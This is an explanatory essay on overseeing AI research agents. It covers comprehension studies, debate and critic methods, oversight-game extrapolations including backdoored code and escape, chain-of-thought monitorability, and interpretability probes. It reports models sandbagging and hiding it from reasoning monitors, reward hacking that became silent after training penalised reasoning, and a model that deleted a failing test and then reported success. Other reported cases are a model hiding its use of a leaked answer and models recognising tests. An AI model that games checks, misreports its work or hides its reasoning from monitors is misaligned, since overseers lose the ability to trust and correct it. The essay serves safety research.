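Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits files itself, whereas a chatbot's user has to put the code in place. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used the agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code without looking at it, and had 20 minutes to add new features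 without the agent.

Students with the agent built better websites in less time, but scored much lower on the questions. One of them said, "I didn't have to think at all." The students who had used the agent did slightly better at adding features, apparently because they started from better code, but they did worse once the researchers took the quality of the first website into account.

The agent showed its edits for approval, so the experiment also gives some evidence about reviewing. Students who let the edits go through automatically answered about 62% of the questions correctly. Those who accepted all of the agent's changes with one click averaged 66%, and those who approved each file separately averaged 78%. Even this last group scored below the average for students who wrote the code themselves. It had only seven students, and they knew more about web programming beforehand, so it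 is hard to say how much the reviewing itself helped.

Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern among their chatbot users. Four people who asked for code and pasted it in averaged 39% on the quiz. Two people who did the same, but then asked the chatbot questions about the code, averaged 86% and took four and a half minutes longer. Six people are too few to establish the size of this effect, and those who asked questions may already have been more curious. If the effect holds up, a few minutes of well-chosen questions could restore much of the understanding a person loses by delegating.

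### How much the lost knowledge matters for finding errors

Knowing less about code matters most to an overseer if it makes faults harder to find. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot. For a third task, they read only the description. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's own programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They did not mention this part of the experiment until the programming was over, so that nobody would study the code more than usual.

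| Code that participants searched | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants remembered the original line for 59% of the errors they found in code they had written alone, but for only 34% of those they found in code they had written with the chatbot. Someone who remembers the original line can notice the change without working out the logic again.

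On tasks this small, the chatbot's benefits still outweighed its drawbacks. It cut the average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, while participants searched for half a minute longer and missed about one more error in twelve. The difference in search speed between the two kinds of code was barely statistically significant. Several participants expected the drawbacks to be greater with larger programs.

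Participants did not spend the time they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed that they tested the chatbot's code about as much as code that participants had written alone. Ten participants admitted to checking the chatbot's code only superficially, and one of them described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done".

Supervising a research agent is closer to the last row of the table, because the agent chooses the approach, writes the code and runs it before the supervisor sees it. Oertel's participants missed a third of the errors in unfamiliar code, even though each program was a single short function and they knew it contained errors. They also marked correct code as faulty in 13% of cases, compared with 2% for code they had written alone.

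Some experiments find no clear loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues describe one with 21 participants in which AI made no major difference. In another, with 15 participants, an AI assistant improved people's performance but left their understanding of the code about the same. Experiments this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Strong programmers may be able to use AI without losing skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests. These contests do not allow AI, so they may select people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising. AI laboratories also hire selectively, and their staff may resemble this group more than they resemble students.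 But a programmer can keep their general skill and still know little about a particular piece of code that an agent wrote.

### Critics and debates

A company can also give its reviewers AI help. In an early test, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people chat with an unreliable AI assistant while they answered difficult questions (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). These people did substantially better than both the assistant alone and people without help. An assistant can therefore be useful even when it makes mistakes, as long as its user catches some of them.

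A critique model gives more focused help by listing possible faults in a piece of work, ideally along with where each one occurs and why it matters. The reviewer checks each item and then decides whether to accept the work. The method relies on faults usually being easier to confirm than to find. For example, a reviewer may need an hour to notice that test answers have leaked into the training data, but only a minute to confirm it once the model has identified the file.

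How much a critic helps depends on whether the reviewer keeps looking for errors that the critic didn't list. Suppose a reviewer alone finds 67% of the errors in unfamiliar code, as Oertel's participants did, and a critic lists 80%. If the reviewer still searches as thoroughly as before, and the two miss errors independently, together they miss about 7% of the errors (0.33 × 0.20). If the reviewer only goes through the list, the review misses 20%. With a critic that lists half of the errors, a reviewer who relied on the list would do worse than one who had no help.

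Reviewers who use an AI critic's list of faults are subject to automation bias. They may miss a fault that isn't on the list, or reject good work because of a confident but mistaken criticism. People also tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for scalable oversight. A reviewer who has begun to trust a critic may read its next list less carefully.

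Debate tries to reduce reliance on a single helper. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used a common version in which two models receive the same question and defend different answers. They argue for three rounds, and each can respond to everything the other has written. A judge who cannot see the source material reads the debate and picks a winner. The hope is that each model will attack the other's false claims, so the judge only has to follow the dispute instead of investigating the whole subject. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which judges could become more accurate by interacting with a stronger model.

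Debate can fail because the two models cooperate to deceive the judge, or because some positions are easier to argue for whether or not they are true. A debater might also make an argument so long and tangled that the opponent can't find the flaw. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites theoretical work on when debate favours the truth despite such obfuscated arguments. The proofs concern idealised debaters and judges, so they don't establish how well a tired researcher would judge a long transcript.

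### Oversight as a game between unequal players

All these methods depend on how far the overseen system's ability exceeds the overseer's. Engels and colleagues tried to measure this dependence by treating oversight as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a model that tries to get past it, called Houdini. Both players were AI models, so the results apply only indirectly to human reviewers.

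Each model has a general rating, which comes from a website where users compare chatbots. It also has two ratings for each game, one for how well it plays the Guard and one for how well it plays Houdini. All of these are Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If Houdini's rating in a game is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard who is 100 points behind wins 36% of games, and one who is 400 points behind wins 9%.

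Below some level of general ability, a model cannot play a given game at all, and above some level, more ability doesn't help, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. Between these levels, the researchers assume that a model's rating at the game rises linearly with its general rating. The slope can differ between Guard and Houdini, and it determines which side benefits as models improve.

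The researchers fitted such lines to four games with up to 14 models. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | Houdini's aim | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | Guard | 51.7% |
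| Mafia | Avoid being identified by a group of villagers | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in a working program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Guard | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is close to no oversight. The models' general ratings spanned 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so every figure in the last column extrapolates beyond the gaps the researchers tested.

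Backdoor Code is the game most like reviewing an agent's code, and the only one in which greater ability helped Houdini more than its opponent. Stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, though they were no better at hiding them. The programs were also short, and people could often have spotted the backdoors easily.

### When a chain of overseers helps

A weak overseer might do better by working in stages. It first oversees a slightly stronger model. If that succeeds, the stronger model is trusted to oversee the next one, and so on up to the target model. Each stage is easier because the capability gap is smaller, but every stage has to succeed.

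Suppose the target's general rating is 500 points above the overseer's, and the game gives the overseer (Guard) a 200-point advantage over a target (Houdini) of equal general ability. If game ratings rise point for point with general ratings, the target is 500 − 200 = 300 points ahead in the game. With two stages, each gap in general ability is 250 points, so Houdini is only 50 points ahead at each stage. The formula gives the following results.

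| Number of stages | Houdini's lead at each stage | Chance of success at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 points | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 points | 54.8% | 16.4% |

Two stages are best here, but they add only about three percentage points. With three stages, the Guard is more likely to win than lose each one, but it fails more often overall because it has more chances to fail.

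Chains can help much more if the game favours overseers more strongly. If overseers have a 600-point advantage at equal ability and the target is 1,000 points stronger than the overseer, one stage succeeds 9% of the time, and five or six stages succeed 62% of the time. If the game gives overseers no advantage at equal ability, a chain lowers the success rate. Against a target 500 points stronger, the rate falls from 5.3% with one stage to 3.7% with two.

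In 2022, OpenAI believed that evaluating research is easier than producing it, which can be read as a claim about this advantage. A chain of AI overseers could oversee work far beyond human ability if the advantage is large, but if it is small, adding overseers achieves little and effort would be better spent making the work easier to check.

Engels and colleagues also show why the pace of research matters. If oversight of each new generation of AI fails 10% of the time and any failure is permanent, the chance of having avoided failure falls to one half after about 6.6 generations. That takes more than three years if a new generation arrives every six months, but 13 months if one arrives every two months.

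The calculation treats the stages as independent, but a fault that one trusted model misses could easily carry over to the next. It also assumes that someone can tell whether a stage has succeeded. Houdini's behaviour came from prompts that told a model to play a part, and a model trained to deceive might play it better.

### From short tasks to weeks of research

None of these experiments tested experts who had supervised agents for weeks. Researchers choose short tasks with known answers so they can count a reviewer's mistakes. On an open research question, they can't tell how many faults the reviewer missed.

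Professional overseers have some advantages over the participants. They can take more than ten minutes, repeat an experiment or consult a colleague, and they learn from experience where a particular model tends to go wrong. The judges in Kirgis and colleagues' evaluations had this kind of expertise and were not fooled by the agents' papers. The sharp rise in errors that Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured may therefore not apply to an expert who has two days for a review, though it could apply to the same expert with forty reports to approve in one morning.

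The faults in real research are also harder to see than planted errors. Oertel's errors were small changes to single lines, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Epoch AI's agents had reported a lucky training run as progress, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents had dropped reasonable ideas after small tests. Every line of code in such a project may be correct, so a reviewer has to ask what the agent tried earlier and what it should have tried instead. The final report may not include either.

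The direction of these results probably carries over to research supervision better than their size does. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and supervising several agents involves the kind of divided attention that produces it. People will probably also understand less as their role shrinks from writing code to approving a report. But a 17-point gap on a quiz about one Python library gives no basis for estimating how many faults a research supervisor would miss.

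A company could measure that directly by planting realistic faults in its agents' projects and counting how many its reviewers find. If reviewers caught about two thirds, the company would need around 85 planted faults to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. At one fault per project and two days per review, the test would take 170 days of expert time. A large laboratory could spare that much time, but it would have to repeat the test when new models began to make different kinds of mistakes.

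## Tests of what a model's reasoning and internals reveal

Owen and Bye learned about their agents' lucky training runs mainly from what the agents wrote while they worked, not from the final reports. A model's chain of thought can reveal intentions that the finished code doesn't. OpenAI has relied on reading this text more than on any other method to learn how its models behave in new situations, but in 2026 it found in its own tests that the text was becoming less informative. Researchers can also study the computations inside a model, though the tools for this are less mature.

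### Why models put their plans in writing

A language model computes each token by sending numbers through a fixed stack of layers. The last layer's result normally returns to the first layer only as a written token. A single pass through the layers may be enough to multiply 7 by 8, but not to work out a long proof, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives this need to write things down as one of two reasons why people can monitor a model's reasoning. The other is that models had difficulty keeping information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

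Training also affects how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Suppose that during reinforcement learning an agent writes that it is going to fake a test result. If the score depends only on the final answer, that sentence doesn't lower the score, so training gives the agent no direct reason to leave it out. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI tries not to grade the reasoning for this reason. The company also hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to clean it up. Pachocki adds that a model may still never mention a bad tendency if it can act on it without reasoning in writing.

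Early experiments were encouraging. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older model, read the reasoning of the stronger o3-mini as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o could catch far more reward hacking this way than by watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) made the same case for later models. A weaker model can therefore oversee a stronger one, as long as the stronger model writes down what it is doing.

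Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, Pachocki among them, took a joint position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They called readable reasoning "a unique opportunity for AI safety" and recommended more research on monitoring it, while accepting that some misbehaviour would slip through, as it does with every other known method. Competitors seldom agree on a safety method in public. They also regarded the opportunity as fragile, and Korbak lists four ways to lose it:

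- The reasoning could drift away from readable English.
- Developers could train on the reasoning itself, which would teach models what to leave out.
- Training on something else, such as the final answer, could change the reasoning indirectly.
- New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning internally, which Korbak finds the most worrying.

### How to measure monitorability

To measure how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning, researchers need cases where they already know what the model did. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof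 that needs a particular theorem. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to tell whether the result has a property that researchers can check separately, such as whether the model hacked its reward.

A monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of reward hacks and clears 80% of honest solutions scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flags each case at random with 50% probability scores 0.25 on average.

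OpenAI gives its monitors an agent's reasoning alone, its actions alone, or both, for the same work. Actions are often enough to catch highly destructive behavior, such as deleting a company's data. They are much less useful for catching sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. An agent that holds back on safety research produces the same weak results as an agent that lacks the ability, and only its reasoning may show the difference.

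### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitoring only the chain of thought reveals less about Astra than about its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. The gap narrows when OpenAI compares longer chains of thought of similar length.

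In two of the tests, though, the gap remained even for long reasoning. A change OpenAI made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning contained a justification that seemed independent of the change. Anyone reading it would have got a wrong explanation of the model's behaviour.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning by giving them instructions such as to think only in lowercase letters. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model, complied 1.7% of the time. OpenAI had welcomed models' poor control over their reasoning in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

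Astra can also solve harder problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that Astra solves half of competition mathematics problems this way at a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high because the model might have seen some of the problems in training. It also found that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases, though people could generally still follow it.

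The most serious results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to misbehave and hide it. When asked to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra and Sol both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A monitor that read their reasoning recognised nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also covers actions, caught almost none of either model's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried this.

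Misbehaviour that requires visible actions is easier to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a copy of the company's systems, Astra evaded reasoning-only monitors much more often than Sol did. A monitor designed for the test, which saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning, caught nearly every attempt. Astra also could not solve hard mathematics problems in secret while doing another task, so it still seems unable to hide a long piece of reasoning.

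In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target but did not ask it to hide anything. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught every attack when OpenAI did not mention the monitoring. When OpenAI did mention it, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor missed some of the attacks.

| Test | What OpenAI asked for | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for a way around a restriction after a warning | An ordinary task | 64% | 19% |
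| Attacks a planted target outside its task | A very hard security task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Writes its reasoning in a prescribed form | Control of the reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Monitor spots deliberate mistakes from the reasoning | Bad answers, without detection | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

Astra is better behaved than Sol in the first two rows but harder to monitor in the last two. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion is "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests that push the model to evade its monitors. These tests show that Astra can evade monitors, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

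The ability alone still makes clean reasoning weaker evidence. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is deliberately underperforming and trying to hide it. If a monitor would catch 99% of such cases and raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 0.01%. If it would catch 11%, the chance falls only to about 0.9%.

Some of the evidence that Astra behaves well also depends on its chain of thought. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. OpenAI judged misbehaviour in these tasks from the chain of thought, so a model that wrote less about its intentions could have received fewer flags for the same behaviour. This can't explain the planted-target result, because OpenAI checked for actual attacks in that test and found that Astra made none. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but we can't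 tell from the simulation by how much.

### Pachocki's three reasons

OpenAI's chief scientist published his explanation three days after the release. Pachocki names three causes:

1. Agents now reason while they exchange messages with people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of these messages, so the line between text they grade and text they leave alone has blurred.
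2. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has improved, and models are now much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

All three come from making models more capable or giving them more to do, so fixing a bug won't remove them. The first will probably grow as companies hand research to teams of agents that coordinate in writing. Pachocki thinks better training methods may reverse some of the decline. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that he expects monitoring to keep getting harder, which is one of his reasons for wanting companies to slow down.

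OpenAI does not fully know why Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the reasoning significantly, and it rules out a change of architecture as the cause. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had begun to use recurrent depth, a technique that sends numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. That would allow more reasoning between one written word and the next. OpenAI disputes the report that a new technique made Astra less transparent. Outsiders can't settle the matter, and OpenAI is still investigating.

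### When training punishes open reasoning

Companies have accidentally broken the rule of keeping a model's reasoning out of its grading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning, during a small training run that was not part of any product. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

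During training with a penalty based partly on the model's reasoning, the model used words related to reward hacking 61% less often in that reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty was not based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the first penalty is the likely cause of the drop.

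If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while a monitor that counted suspicious words showed a large improvement. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic had a similar accident in models that it did use. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, about 8% of the chains of thought in Claude Mythos Preview's training reached the system that assigns rewards. The same error had affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time, and its effect is unclear. One commenter argued that the tasks involved, such as office work, have results that a grader can check without considering the model's reasoning. The reply was that a grader could easily have penalized a model for writing that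 it intended to cheat.

People could have found this error with very little reading if they knew what to look for. If 8% of training episodes contain it, a random sample of 100 misses it with probability 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. An earlier fault of the same kind affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would miss it at least 99% of the time.

*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argues that such mistakes will become more likely as AI systems take over development. Agents mostly try to do well on whatever someone might check, and a mistake like this doesn't make the trained model look worse. Google's figures suggest it can even make the model look better. An automated laboratory could damage one of its means of oversight this way and see only better results.

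### Reading the numbers inside a model

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and try to work out what they represent. This research doesn't depend on what the model writes.

The simplest tool is a probe, which looks for one thing at a time. To find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, researchers can write pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, except that one of each pair calls it a test. They record the activations for both and subtract the averages:

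v = (average activations for test prompts) − (average activations for ordinary prompts).

To score a new text with activations a, researchers multiply each number in a by the matching number in v and add the results. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If test prompts average (3, 1) and ordinary prompts average (1, 1), then v is the difference, (2, 0). A new text with activations (2.8, 4) scores 5.6, close to the 6 of a typical test prompt and far from the 2 of an ordinary one.

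Probes are easy to build and take little compute to run, but they also pick up any other difference between the two sets of prompts. If the test prompts are more formal, the probe may partly measure formality. Researchers also have to think of a danger before they can build a probe for it.

A newer tool, the activation verbalizer, turns activations into short English descriptions, so researchers don't have to decide in advance what they are looking for. Anthropic used one in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, and the model deleted that test's file. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The model never wrote anything about grading, but the verbalizer's descriptions at that point included worry about a penalty for deleting tests.

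A description can sound plausible without matching what the model computed, so Anthropic compared the description with the results of a second method. This method splits activations into features, recurring patterns that researchers label by looking at the texts in which each is strongest. The features showed signs that the model was knowingly breaking rules, but no signs that it was thinking about a grader. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer's description and suspects that the collection of features was too small. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden thoughts about grading affected what the model did.

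Internal evidence can also help show whether a model did something by accident or on purpose. An earlier version of the model ran an overly broad search and found the answer to its own task, which it was not supposed to see. It then used the answer and hid that it had done so. A record of these actions would not have shown whether the model meant to find the answer. But no worrying features were active when it wrote the search, and features linked to cheating became strongly active once the answer appeared, so the search was probably an honest mistake and the dishonesty came afterwards.

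### Models that recognise a test

Tests can predict how a model will behave elsewhere only if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises a test, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. The evaluation group Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs of one simulated research task, compared with 36% for Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

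A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for this in Mythos Preview by applying the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies in automated behaviour tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that the model mentioned being tested in 1.1% of its replies and the verbalizer found signs of awareness in 6.8%. Both occurred in only 0.3% of replies. Another 9.4% of replies were ambiguous.

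Anthropic's headline figure is higher, at about 29%, but it counts conversations, each with many replies, that contain at least one sign of awareness the model didn't mention. If each reply had an independent 6.5% chance of showing such a sign, about 29% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. Comparing that 29% of conversations with the 1% of replies that openly mention awareness would greatly exaggerate how much the model leaves unsaid. When both are counted by reply, internal signs of awareness were about six times as common as open mentions.

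The verbalizer also flagged only about a quarter of the replies in which the model openly mentioned a test. It read the activations before each reply began, so it could not detect a suspicion that arose later, and it may have missed others. False alarms seem to be a smaller problem, since the verbalizer found signs of awareness in only seven of about 2,700 replies from ordinary work inside Anthropic.

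Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but its results were noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer's. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, and Anthropic puts more trust in the cases that both instruments flagged.

Researchers can also use a probe's direction to change a model's behaviour. When Anthropic weakened the activations associated with awareness of being tested in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, mainly by cooperating with people who wanted to misuse it. It still misbehaved less than two earlier models did without this change. So the ordinary tests had made the model look a little better than it was, but probably not much. The model's written reasoning could not have shown this.

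Anthropic considered the 29% low enough, together with its other evidence, to say that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. The problem persists in later models. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and does not always put that awareness into words.

### A race between interpretability and capability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be unacceptable for people to know nothing about how it worked. He hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models, and Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most problems in a model this way by 2027.

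The work on Mythos Preview is progress towards that goal. Anthropic used evidence from a leading model's internals before releasing it, and learned things that the model had not written down. But Anthropic found only some of the problems in some of the transcripts, and no one can check whether a method finds most problems without knowing how many there are.

Anthropic had less success explaining where the model's behaviour came from. Cheating on tasks and overstepping instructions became more common during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic tried to trace the increase to particular features but mostly failed, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. In some cases it succeeded with the much simpler method of searching the training data for key phrases from the bad behaviour, which turned up examples that had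 rewarded something very similar.

A researcher could also label a feature correctly and still be wrong about what strengthening it would do. Anthropic found a feature linked to unsafe code and strengthened it in a case where the model was searching for passwords and other credentials it should not have used. The model then refused to continue more often. In other cases, a moderate increase made the bad action more common, and a larger one led to refusals. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky idea and the fact that it is bad.

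People can't examine all of this by hand, so they have begun to automate interpretability too. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write explanations for more than 300,000 neurons in a much older model, GPT-2, and to score how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. Most of the explanations scored poorly. Verbalizers are a later example of this automation, and Anthropic used another model to grade a verbalizer's descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. Automation makes it possible to examine this much material, but anyone who reads the final percentage now also depends on the accuracy of the verbalizer and the grader.

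Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 for more modest aims. He doubted that interpretability would ever reliably detect deception on its own, and recommended it as one of several layers of defence. Even a weak detector can be valuable in that role. For example, if reading a model's reasoning caught 11% of deliberate underperformance and a probe independently caught half, using both would reduce the share that escapes from 89% to about 45%. This would require good evidence of how often the probe is right, but not a full account of how the model works.

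Pachocki is also modest about how much the science can explain. He compares the study of AI models to neuroscience, where researchers discover many small mechanisms but cannot describe the behaviour of the whole in a way that people can fully understand. OpenAI wants to combine reading models' reasoning with monitors that have access to activations, but such monitors work best on dangers that people have already thought of. Amodei's more ambitious programme would matter most for unforeseen dangers.

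### Why tools for reading models go out of date

A monitor that reads English can read the reasoning of almost any model that writes English. A probe, however, must be rebuilt for every model, because a direction that stood for "this is a test" in the old model's activations generally stands for nothing in particular in the new model's. As chains of thought become less informative, overseers have to depend more on such model-specific tools.

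Rebuilding a probe is quick, and agents could do much of the work. Checking it takes longer, because researchers need cases where they know the truth. If checking takes four weeks and a new model arrives every six months, the company has tested tools for about 85% of the time that each model is its newest. If a new model arrives every six weeks, that falls to about 33%. The changes Anthropic saw within a single model's training suggest that even a new round of training could make a check out of date.

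New architectures could do more damage to monitorability. An agent that judges designs only by a capability score has no reason to prefer one that reasons in readable text. If a design that keeps its reasoning internal scores slightly higher, the agent will recommend it, and people may lose their best way to see how the next model reasons for a small gain in capability. Korbak recommends measuring monitorability and using the results in decisions about training and release, which would at least make the loss visible.

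Adding monitorability to the score that agents try to raise is risky. Astra could make its reasoning less informative on request, so a model might be able to distort the measurement, and Google's accident shows that training can make reasoning look better while behaviour gets worse. It is safer to keep the measurement out of training and let people use it to reject a design. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it did not specify the limit in the system card.

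## Machine-checked mathematics: correct results that people have yet to understand

Monitors and probes make mistakes, and it is hard to measure how often. Mathematicians have a far more reliable tool, because a computer can check every step of a proof, however strange the thinking behind it. In autumn 2026, AI systems produced proofs much faster than people could read them. Verification mostly kept up, but people understood some of the proofs only later and have yet to understand others.

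### What a person still has to read

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The check is the same no matter who wrote the proof or how they found it, so nobody has to trust an AI system to rely on a proof it wrote.

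But the kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless Lean version allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

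That slip does little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a faulty definition counted every odd number as prime, the formal version would be trivial to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof even though it didn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

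People therefore have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. This often takes minutes, but not always. When the company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the statement relied on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

Kernels can also have bugs. AI models got very good at finding them in 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. His *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes a checker he built that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Mathematicians can also run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, which are much less likely to share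 a mistake than two AI monitors with similar training.

### Seventeen million lines, certified in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from well-understood exceptions at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If true, it would give the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

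On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a related family of functions. Alpöge published the proof as 175,187 files of Lean code, with about 17 million lines and almost no comments, and did not publish a paper. Reading the code at ten seconds per line would take about 23 years of full-time work.

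According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, two of the files contain the whole claim. Volunteers had added the statement of the original hypothesis to mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, years before the proof. They noted there that they did it "just for fun", and experts had since vetted the statement. The people who wrote it therefore had no stake in making this proof succeed.

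The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers had accepted every step. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

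Lermen's human readers would need this kind of compression. Someone who understands the page or two stating a formally proved result knows exactly what the millions of lines of proof establish, but does not learn why the result is true.

### What a shorter proof makes easier

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that this removed only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The final argument made up 6.6% of the code. Most of the rest developed the tools it needed, including large areas of theory that the library lacked.

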